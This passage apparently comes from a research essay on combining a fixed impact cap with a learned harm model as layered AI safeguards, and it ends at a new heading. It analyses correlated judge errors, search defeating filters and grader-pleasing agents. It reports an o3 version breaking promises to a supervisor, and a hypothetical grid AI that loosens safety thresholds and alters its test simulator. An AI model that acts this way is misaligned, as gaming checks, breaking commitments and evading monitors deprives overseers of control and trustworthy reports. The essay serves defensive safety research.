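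Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the difference with an American Airlines flight in 1997. A monitor on the plane treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The plane had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as designed, but a fast roll was a poor sign of faulty data.

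Impact is also only a sign of catastrophe, so AUP could measure an agent's gain in power exactly and still miss a catastrophe that involves no such gain. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the quality of such a sign varies from case to case, so engineers should estimate how reliable it is rather than how likely it is to be perfect. The covariance then matters again, because cases where impact is a poor sign may also be hard for the learned model.

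The multiplication could still work for a narrower limit. Suppose the chemical plant has a valve that physically cannot release more than 20 tons. Engineers could inspect and test it until they were nearly certain it was perfect, and then multiply for disasters that require a larger release, though not for the 15-ton poison.

Using both layers also blocks more harmless plans than using one, since either layer can block a plan. If each wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless plans, and they do so independently, together they block almost 2 percent.

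Unlike in the software experiments, an agent chooses its plans, whereas the formulas average over situations that arise by chance. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 catastrophic plans and would carry out any that got past both layers. If each plan independently has a 0.01 percent chance of getting past both, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent. If each has a 0.32 percent chance, it is 96 percent. A low average failure rate therefore protects people less as the agent considers more plans.

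Measuring the joint failure rate is also harder than it was for Knight and Leveson, who could run a million cases and count the failures. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. To test a coarse limit and a learned model together, researchers would need thousands of scenarios that represent the catastrophes an agent might cause, and nobody knows what a representative sample of those would look like.

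The results from coding agents apply most directly to a design that uses a second language model in place of the value-free limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. A value-free measure differs from a learned model much more than two language models do from each other, so its errors should overlap less with the learned model's, unless both depend on something else in common, such as the same description of the world.

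## Causes that can make both layers fail together

A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that disables several safeguards at once. The coarse limit and the learned model measure different things, but they may depend on the same forecast, the same description of the world and the same company's decisions. Designers can remove some of these shared causes with little effort, but others are present in any agent that plans ahead.

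### A shared forecast

Both layers usually assess an action before the agent takes it, so both need a prediction of its effects. As Lindner and colleagues explain, an impact measure can count delayed effects only if a simulator or model predicts what happens after the action. The harm model needs the same information to rate those effects. If the chemical plant's simulator omits a reaction between the waste and river water that produces a poisonous gas, it will predict a small, harmless release, and both layers will approve it.

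Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well seven language models could foresee such trouble. The models read recorded runs of AI agents doing office work or household tasks and predicted whether current and later actions would break safety rules. Their accuracy could be high even when they missed many risky actions, because most actions were safe. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a model that calls everything safe is 95 percent accurate. Several models also found far fewer risks when they had to look beyond the current action, so they may miss catastrophes that develop slowly.

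Better information about each action may not be enough to make an agent safer. In one test, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and gave the agent the real result instead of a forecast. The agent scored 84.7 out of 100 for following the safety rules, compared with 85.1 with ordinary forecasts and 76.8 with no forecasts. Reversed forecasts produced the highest safety score, 90.1, but the agent's task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

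For some effects, designers can avoid forecasts by responding to what actually happens, as with a valve that shuts after 20 tons of waste have flowed through it. This works when harm builds up slowly enough to interrupt, but not for a deletion that takes effect at once.

### The same description and the same baseline

Even a perfect forecast covers only the features in the agent's description of the world. If the clinic's agent describes files by size and date but not by who relies on them, neither layer can connect a deleted file with a patient.

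Each layer could have its own description. But an impact measure needs fairly coarse features, because almost any action changes something in a very detailed description. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may benefit from revising its own features to make better predictions, and its designers would then lose control over how coarse those features are. A separate description is therefore safer if it comes from outside the agent. For example, an air monitor beside the plant could detect a gas that the agent's model does not include.

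A shared baseline can also hide a harm from both layers. Suppose the plant's cooling pump needs a new command every minute and the agent stops sending them. The plant overheats, but it would also have overheated if the agent had done nothing, so the measured impact is zero. A harm model that rates only the agent's changes from that baseline will also miss the overheating.

Designers can fix this for the learned layer by having it rate the outcome itself, since an overheated plant is bad whatever baseline it is compared with. The coarse limit needs a safer baseline, such as a standard routine that experts write for the plant. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing one takes time and isn't always possible.

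### Setting the limit by watching the agent

Designers often lower the impact limit's penalty weight λ until the agent behaves well in tests. If the learned harm model is running during these tests, it may be the reason the agent behaves well, and the designers could weaken the limit without noticing.

Suppose the designers test the chemical plant in a simulation that includes the toxic reaction A and the harmless reaction B but leaves out the disastrous reaction C. With the learned model switched on, the agent picks B at every λ from 0 to about 0.83. The tests look the same at 0.5 and 0.05, so the designers might choose 0.05 to avoid restricting other useful plans. In the real plant, where C is available, the agent still picks B at 0.5 but picks C at 0.05. The learned model's error about C causes harm only because the designers weakened the limit after seeing the model rate A and B accurately.

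Automatic tuning can have the same weakness. Overman and Bayati's method lowers the penalty weight whenever the system records no loss, and in their experiments a language model recorded the losses.

This cause is probably the easiest to remove. Before they see the agent do anything, designers can work out how much waste the surrounding area could absorb and set the limit from that figure. They can also test the limit with the learned model switched off, in simulations that include known disasters. Either approach may rule out some useful plans that tuning would have allowed.

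### Human data inside the limit

Designers may want to use human data to choose the impact limit's auxiliary goals or weights, so that the limit ignores trivial changes. If the harm model learned from the same data, errors in the data affect both layers.

How much this matters depends on how far the limit relies on the data. Suppose the impact of the plant's waste is a blend of its mass in tons and its estimated harm, and a share m of the blend comes from the estimate. Reaction C releases 100 tons and has an estimated harm of 5, so its measured impact is

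100(1 − m) + 5m.

A cap of 20 stops C unless m is about 84 percent or more. But a disaster that releases only 25 tons and has the same estimated harm gets under the cap once m reaches 25 percent. A small amount of human data therefore weakens the cap against disasters only slightly above it, but has little effect on protection against the heaviest ones.

Designers can remove this cause by setting the weights by hand, or reduce it by giving every ton a minimum weight. Collecting the weights from a different group of people would help with individual raters' mistakes, but not with dangers that nobody recognizes.

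### Commercial pressure

Safeguards cost money and make agents less useful. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents that had to pass a forecast check before acting processed about 6.3 times as much text on office tasks as agents without one. The task score of one model, GPT-5.6-Terra, fell from 89.8 to 85.2. A company that is losing customers could reduce these drawbacks by raising the impact cap and the harm threshold in the same release, which would weaken both layers even if they work as designed.

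Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can affect a voluntary commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge, partly because an executive saw little sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy covers whole models, but a voluntary cap on an agent's impact would face similar pressure.

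If a regulator set the cap by law, the company could weaken its harm model but not the cap. A value-free cap suits regulation because an inspector can check that a valve shuts at 20 tons much more easily than they can check that a neural network rates harm correctly.

### Search

The more plans an agent searches through, the likelier it is to find one that gets past both layers, even if their failures are otherwise independent. With a chance of 1 in 10,000 for each catastrophic plan, the chance that at least one of n independent plans gets through is

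1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If the two layers together let through one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 such plans has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, and an agent that tries 46,000 has a 99 percent chance. To keep the chance near 1 percent for 10,000 plans, the layers would have to let through only about one in a million.

The result assumes that the plans are independent. If the 10,000 plans are minor variations on ten basic ideas, and the variations on each idea pass or fail together, the chance is only about 0.1 percent. But an agent that learns from each rejection could do better than one that tries plans at random. An agent that maximizes its score will also tend to favor plans whose harm the learned model underestimates.

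Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyzed a similar problem. A system produces K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score from several evaluators. Averaging tends to cancel the errors peculiar to each evaluator but leaves the errors they share. Apart from any constant bias, the average score overstates the chosen candidate's quality by an expected amount of at most

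√(2v · ln K),

where v measures the spread of the errors in the average score. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 doubles this bound. More evaluators reduce v, but only so far. In the simplest case, if the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of evaluators lowers the bound by only 29 percent compared with a single one.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that nobody can find the shared error from the evaluators' scores alone, because the candidates might be as good as the scores suggest. So even if a plan passes both the coarse limit and the harm model, the two may share a mistake. Designers need outside evidence, such as what happened when an agent carried out similar plans.

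In one experiment, five judges scored 32 candidate answers to each of 120 math problems. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct candidate, but the answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10 percent. That was still slightly better than using a single judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had earlier found a similar limit in models that score answers during training. Using several models reduced the exploitation of their errors but did not end it, because they all made similar mistakes.

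This analysis applies most directly to designs that add the two penalties together. A hard cap excludes any plan that exceeds it, however high the plan scores, but a search can still find plans whose impact is measured wrongly.

Designers can't remove search without removing planning, but they can restrict it. A reward with an upper limit gives the agent less reason to keep looking once it has a good plan. A guard could also call a person after a set number of rejections. With a limit of 20, the chance that a catastrophic plan gets through before the call is about 0.2 percent. The limit works only if the agent has to submit its plans to the guard to learn whether they pass. An agent that can predict the guard's decisions could search privately and submit only the plan that will pass.

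### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai asked which conditions could defeat several alignment techniques at once. They chose seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor.
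- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined work.

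They compared these with seven failure modes. Developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. Capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to fake good behavior. Several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking work may be almost as hard as doing it. Finally, good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means that the failure mode threatens the technique.

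| Technique | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard checking | Poor carryover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
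| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all fit the usual way of training language models and are cheap to adopt, but they share five failure modes, so combining them adds little protection against those five. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses apart from their cost. Dung and Mai also recommended research on combining debate with representation engineering, because poor carryover is the only failure mode that threatens both. For each of the other failure modes, only one of the two clearly still works, so the pair covers them with little redundancy.

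Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say that it covers only a sample of techniques and failure modes. Some of their ratings also differ between the text and the table. In the text, they say that iterated amplification may be prone to faking and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. They also count capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it as unclear in the table. The table shows only whether a problem could defeat a technique, not how likely that is.

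None of the seven techniques is an impact limit, so this paragraph extends their method to a hard cap that operates outside the agent, and its conclusions are not their findings. A jump in capability would threaten the cap because a much more capable agent might find ways to cause harm that the cap does not measure. Collusion would also threaten it because several agents could divide a large effect so that each stayed below its own cap. The cap would limit the agents' usefulness if the work itself required large effects. Faking, emergent misalignment and poor generalization should matter much less, because the cap works the same way whatever the model has learned. Difficulty of checking is a problem only if the cap depends on forecasts.

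Of the seven techniques, RLHF is the most similar to a harm model trained on people's ratings, so the clearest weakness that the model shares with an external cap is vulnerability to a jump in capability. An impact penalty used in training would share more weaknesses with the harm model, because the agent could fake low impact during training or fail to keep its impact low in new situations.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

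The layers can share errors if both depend on language models, for example if one model predicts effects for the impact measure and another rates their harm. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models share more mistakes.

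Newer studies show that a vote among models may help little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent, but the vote often selected a different one.

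One way to measure the overlap is to ask how many independent judges would be worth as much as a panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

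Models also make correlated errors when they judge safety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on general questions and 0.60 on a set of safety comparisons. On the general questions, all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using different companies' models did not help much, since the errors of leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one.

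Mixing stronger and weaker models helped more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones on the safety comparisons, the effective number of judges rose from about 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 67 to 71 percent.

Designers may also be able to choose models that work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the similarity of 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could shrink their outputs together, then compared the models' errors on ten other sets of questions. Pairs with the least similar outputs had about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most similar outputs. The overlap is therefore partly avoidable, although even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would predict.

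### A fixed rule beside a learned judge

The best evidence for pairing a simple limit with a learned model comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang tested 174 fixed rules, which match dangerous patterns in the text of an action, alongside several language-model judges. The test included 560 actions that a guard should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4 percent of them and one judge missed 10.5 percent. If those failures were independent, the rules and the judge would have had about eight misses in common, and they had seven. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent would have had about six misses in common if their failures were independent, but they had 29.

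Adding the rules to a panel of judges also stopped more dangerous actions than adding another judge. Yang took each of the four possible panels of three judges and counted the dangerous actions that an extra layer would stop. If referring an action to a person counts as a miss, the rules stopped 86 across the four panels, while a fourth judge stopped 22. However, an extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the panels had missed.

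These results support the two-safeguard proposal, but they don't establish that the layers fail independently. Yang found no clear link between the rules' failures and the judges' failures, but the test could have missed a moderate one, and nobody searched for actions that would get past both layers. The rules missed 53 percent of one set of actions, most of which involved cloud services. Every layer missed most of another team's collection of risky commands, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible.

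Yang's rules and judges also read the same text. If a command to delete a file looks routine and the text doesn't mention that the file has no backup, both may miss the danger. A physical cap is less likely to fail for the same reason as a judge, provided that the agent can't change its settings, because the valve responds to the waste itself rather than to a description of it. Most software actions have no equivalent physical limit. The allergy file may be no larger than an old spreadsheet, so a limit on the amount of deleted data wouldn't distinguish between them.

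## What happens when a serious harm is rated as small

A limit on deleted data wouldn't save the clinic's allergy file, so the patients depend on the harm model's rating. The chemical plant example shows how wrong a rating must be to change the agent's choice, and how much damage can follow. The plant's cap of 20 tons rules out the disastrous reaction C. The agent then picks the remaining plan with the highest reward minus estimated harm, which was the harmless reaction B.

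### Changing one number at a time

If the model rates the toxic reaction A at 0.5 instead of its true harm of 6, A scores 9.5 and B scores 9, so the agent picks A. The cap has no effect, because A releases only 2 tons. Any rating below 1 would have the same result, since A earns 1 more than B. The mistake lowers the true value of the outcome by 5, from 9 for B to 4 for A. The plant still does better than if it stood idle, so its owners could tolerate quite a few mistakes like this.

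Now restore A's rating and add a reaction D, a milder version of the 15-ton poison.

| Plan | Reward | Waste (tons) | True harm | Estimated harm | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| D | 12 | 15 | 60 | 1 | 11 | −48 |

D passes the cap, and the agent chooses it. Any rating above 3, however inaccurate, would have made the agent choose B instead. But once the rating is below 3, nothing in the design limits the damage, so the agent would make the same choice even if D's true harm were 600.

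The cap limits tons, so it limits total harm only if the harm per ton is also limited. D does 4 units of harm per ton. If the plant could release nothing worse, 20 tons would do at most 80 units. If some by-product did 100 units per ton, 20 tons would do 2,000, ten times the harm from C. To bound the harm, designers therefore need a figure for the most harm one ton could do, which a value-free limit can't provide. According to Lindner and colleagues, impact penalties assume that the size of an impact corresponds to the size of the side effect, which isn't true of D.

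A lower cap doesn't solve the problem. To keep harm to 12 units at 4 units per ton, the designers would have to set the cap at 3 tons, which would rule out B.

D also falls between the two layers, because it is too serious to count as everyday harm but too light for the cap to stop. Marklund and colleagues grade catastrophes by how much of what people have built up the agent undoes. If what people have built up around the plant is worth 480 units, D undoes 10 percent of it and C would undo about 38 percent. A doesn't register on this scale, even though it poisons people, because its reward exceeds its harm.

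A value-free cap limits measured impact, not harm, so it can't by itself show that people can survive the learned model's everyday mistakes. One possible additional argument is that people will notice a wrong rating and correct it before the damage mounts up. This is plausible for a stained carpet, but not for a poison that acts within an hour.

### Harms the model has no feature for

The model may have rated D at 1 because it has no input that distinguishes D's waste from ordinary waste, and more feedback would not add one.

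In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied agents whose objectives leave out some of what people care about. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually means reducing another. They prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

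One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose each attribute starts at 4, for a total of 16, and the system optimizes only revenue and engagement. At first it can use spare resources, and the total rises to about 19.7. After that, it can increase revenue and engagement only by reducing the other two. When those reach 0, the total has fallen to 14.1. The sum of revenue and engagement has risen throughout, from 8 to 14.1, so a designer who watched only that sum would see steady progress.

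Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Their next result is probably the best theoretical support for pairing a learned model with an impact limit. If the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, and its objective values the other attributes correctly, any gain on the objective is a real gain. In the example, the total would stay at 19.7. A looser limit would still help. If diversity and well-being could each fall by 1, the total would end at 18.8, but if each could fall by 3, it would end at 16, where it started.

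But the limit has to cover the attributes that the objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The plant's cap is based on mass, so it does little to protect whatever D's poison damages.

They also examined regular human corrections, which can affect whether mistakes are survivable. If an agent might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. Corrections are guaranteed to help only if the objective covers the attributes that matter most to people at the time, the agent doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

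### Small each time, or small on average

Small harms can add up to a serious one even when the model rates each action correctly. Suppose each batch at the plant releases a kilogram of waste that does 0.1 units of harm, and the model rates it correctly. Ten thousand batches do 1,000 units of harm, five times as much as C, but release only 10 tons of waste. Even a cap on the plant's cumulative waste would allow them all.

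An agent that adds up the harm over its whole plan would count all 1,000 units. A guard that checks one action at a time and blocks only ratings above 1 would allow every batch. A scale with only the values 0, 5 and 10 would probably round each batch down to 0. Adding up the ratings can also understate the total harm, since a river might absorb the first few thousand batches and lose its fish to the next few thousand. If 10,000 agents release one batch each, no single agent's plan would add up to a serious harm.

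Other harms look small because most people escape them. A harm of 50 to one person in a hundred averages 0.5 per person, the same as a mild annoyance that everyone shares. Losing the clinic's allergy file is an example, since it makes no difference to most patients but could kill a few. A model that learns to predict the typical patient's report will rate the loss at 0, while one that predicts the average will rate it at 0.5, which is accurate but hides the severe injury. Collecting more ratings would make the average more precise without showing what happens to the one patient in a hundred.

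### Harms the model overrates

The opposite error, overrating a harm, mostly makes the agent less useful. If the plant's model rated A at 16 and B at 10, both would score below 0, and without D the plant would stand idle and lose the 9 units that B is worth. This error is usually less serious because an agent that wrongly does nothing loses at most the value of its best plan, provided that doing nothing is safe, whereas the loss from an underrated harm has no such limit.

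Overrating can also cause harm. If the model rated the harmless reaction B at 5.5 and correctly rated the toxic reaction A at 6, B would score 3.5 and A would score 4, so the agent would choose A.

Designers therefore can't make the model safe just by raising all its ratings. Adding 3 to the rating of every reaction would lower D's score to 8 and B's to 6, so D would still score higher. The designers would have to add 11 to stop the agent from preferring D to idling, and the agent would then have no reason to run B either.

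The coarse limit is wrong about benefits in a similar way. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the plant's AI finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. An impact penalty would discourage this because it changes the world.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

Even a model that is right on average will tend to underrate the harm of the plan the agent chooses. Suppose ten plans each do 6 units of harm, and the model's ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The ratings average 6, but the lowest of the ten averages about 2.9. This gap grows as the agent compares more plans.

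| Number of plans, each with a true harm of 6 | Average of the lowest rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where the project with the best estimate tends to do worse than estimated. For the same reason, Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much a search overstates its best candidate grows with the number of candidates.

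When all the plans are equally harmful, picking the one with the lowest rating does no more damage than picking one at random. The danger is that the agent will act when it should do nothing. If each of the ten plans earns a reward of 4, each is really worth −2, but the one the agent picks will appear to be worth about 1.1 on average.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their original figures, found that with three equally good options, the estimate for the chosen one is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If each option is one standard deviation better than the next, this falls to 0.54, and at two standard deviations it falls to 0.21. So the effect on a harm model is fairly small if the model's errors are small compared with the differences between plans.

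A low rating may also partly reflect lower true harm. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this in AI systems that choose among candidate improvements to themselves. If a share h² of the variation in the measurements comes from real differences, then on average the same share of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Suppose the true harms of the ten plans vary around 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the errors have the same standard deviation. Then h² is one half. On average, the lowest-rated plan has a rating of about 1.6 and a true harm of about 3.8. Choosing it does reduce harm, but by only half the apparent amount.

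Plans are more dangerous when the model rates their harm less accurately. Suppose a familiar plan does 6 units of harm and the model rates it exactly. A novel plan that earns the same reward does 10 units, and its rating has an error with a standard deviation of 4. The novel plan will be rated less harmful than the familiar one about 16 percent of the time, and in those cases its rating will average about 3.9. If the agent can choose among ten such novel plans with independent errors, at least one will be rated less harmful than the familiar plan 82 percent of the time. An agent that invents many new plans will therefore often choose one whose harm the model has underrated over a familiar plan that does less harm.

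All these calculations assume random errors, but many errors are systematic. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that fits past data almost perfectly but leads to a worthless choice. The model is wrong at one end of the range, where it predicts the best result. Testing it on fresh data from the same source wouldn't expose the problem, because the model is accurate on nearly all such data. A harm model that had passed tests on thousands of routine plant runs could fail in the same way on an unusual one.

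*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how training can amplify such an error. A language model can produce three outputs, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent and true acceptability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The training reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that only the third output has, so the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The reward looks sensible on the two common outputs because it ranks them correctly. But training multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the output's reward and a smaller τ means stronger optimization. At τ = 0.1, the worst output's share rises from 2 to about 9 percent, and at τ = 0.02 it rises to 86 percent.

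### Agents that learn to please their grader

An agent can also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts monitors of deployed models as graders, so a learned harm model would also be one.

Such an agent is hard to detect because it acts like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy came to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other came to believe the reverse. Any difference in behavior between the copies showed whether the model was following the grader's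 rewards or the leadership's wishes.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

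Over the same run, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between users' wishes, the wishes of OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

An agent like the late version might behave well wherever the harm model's ratings are right. But if the model rates D at only 1 despite the serious harm it would cause, the agent has no separate reason to avoid D. An agent that cared about the harm itself might refuse D despite the rating, but training agents to please their graders could remove this extra protection. Højmark and colleagues add that retraining may not restore it, because an agent that predicts its grader well earns a high reward whatever its motives.

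Their evidence for the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The strength of the effect also varied between models. They tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one comparison, this training raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

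### How much a harm model would need to know

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy tried to calculate how much information about human preferences a capable agent needs to be safe. The agent they study knows exactly how its actions affect the world and maximizes a proxy for the designer's true preferences, such as a reward model trained on human choices.

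They judge performance against two reference values, as in their later definition of catastrophe. Here the upper value is that of uninformed behavior. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and leave the world as it was. The lower value, close to zero, is that of a superintelligent agent maximizing an arbitrary objective. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

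To keep the agent's expected performance at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [V† log₂(V†/v) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − v))]

bits of information about the true preferences. Here v is the expected value of pursuing the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. The average chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried is p, taken for the most attainable outcome. The part in square brackets reflects how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to bring about any particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

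For an agent that maintains software, the paper suggests that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much information. But the amount needed depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. With V† = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = 1 in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million human choices, which is expensive but possible. The requirement becomes too large to meet if safe outcomes are much rarer or any particular outcome is much harder to bring about, and both may well be true in a complex world.

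The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A harm model built from a language model violates this assumption because it can generalize from one poison to another. A second theorem sorts outcomes into groups and lets the agent generalize perfectly within each group but not between groups. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Both theorems apply to an objective that the designer fixes in advance, and the researchers expect continual updates to reduce the burden.

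One example of the danger is a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This greatly increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A limit on the amount of code the AI may change would not stop it, since the edits could be very small.

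The same paper has a more hopeful result, which its authors call Goldilocks' Law. However little information about preferences the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some constraint on the agent that together do better than the starting point. The only condition is that some of the best policies open to an uninformed agent might turn out better than others. The constrained agent maximizes

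λ · (expected proxy reward) − (distance from uninformed behavior).

A larger λ loosens the constraint in this formula, unlike a penalty weight on impact, which tightens the limit as it grows. The distance is a statistical measure of how far the agent's choice of policy is from a random choice among the best uninformed policies.

This supports the idea that a poor model can be useful under a tight enough constraint, but it is far from enough to justify the two safeguards. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy exists, but the harm model that rated D at 1 may not be suitable. The theorem also gives no way to find the right λ, and the improvement could be tiny.

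The constraint limits how unusual the agent's behavior is, not how much the agent changes the world, so it is not an impact measure. If proxy rewards lie between −1 and 1, a λ of 1 can make any policy at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was for the uninformed agent. Suppose D requires a long, exact series of steps that only one uninformed policy in a million would carry out. The constraint then keeps the chance of D below 8 in a million, however inaccurately the harm model rates D, even though the 20-ton cap allows it.

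The cap protects better against a huge release that takes only one careless turn of a valve. An uninformed agent might turn the valve fairly often, so the constraint would do little to prevent that, but the cap would stop the release at 20 tons. The constraint also has to be tight to work. At λ = 10, it could let D become up to 485 million times as likely.

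## What deployed AI agents show about the pairing

Coding agents already use a rough version of this pairing, combining fixed limits with a learned judge. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox determines where the agent can write files, whether it can reach the network and which folders stay protected. A second AI model assesses some of the agent's actions in place of a human supervisor. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar judge in a setting called auto mode, which most individual and team subscribers would get by default from August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The fixed limits are meant to bound the worst case, while the judge deals with mistakes that the limits would allow.

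### A judge that can open the limit

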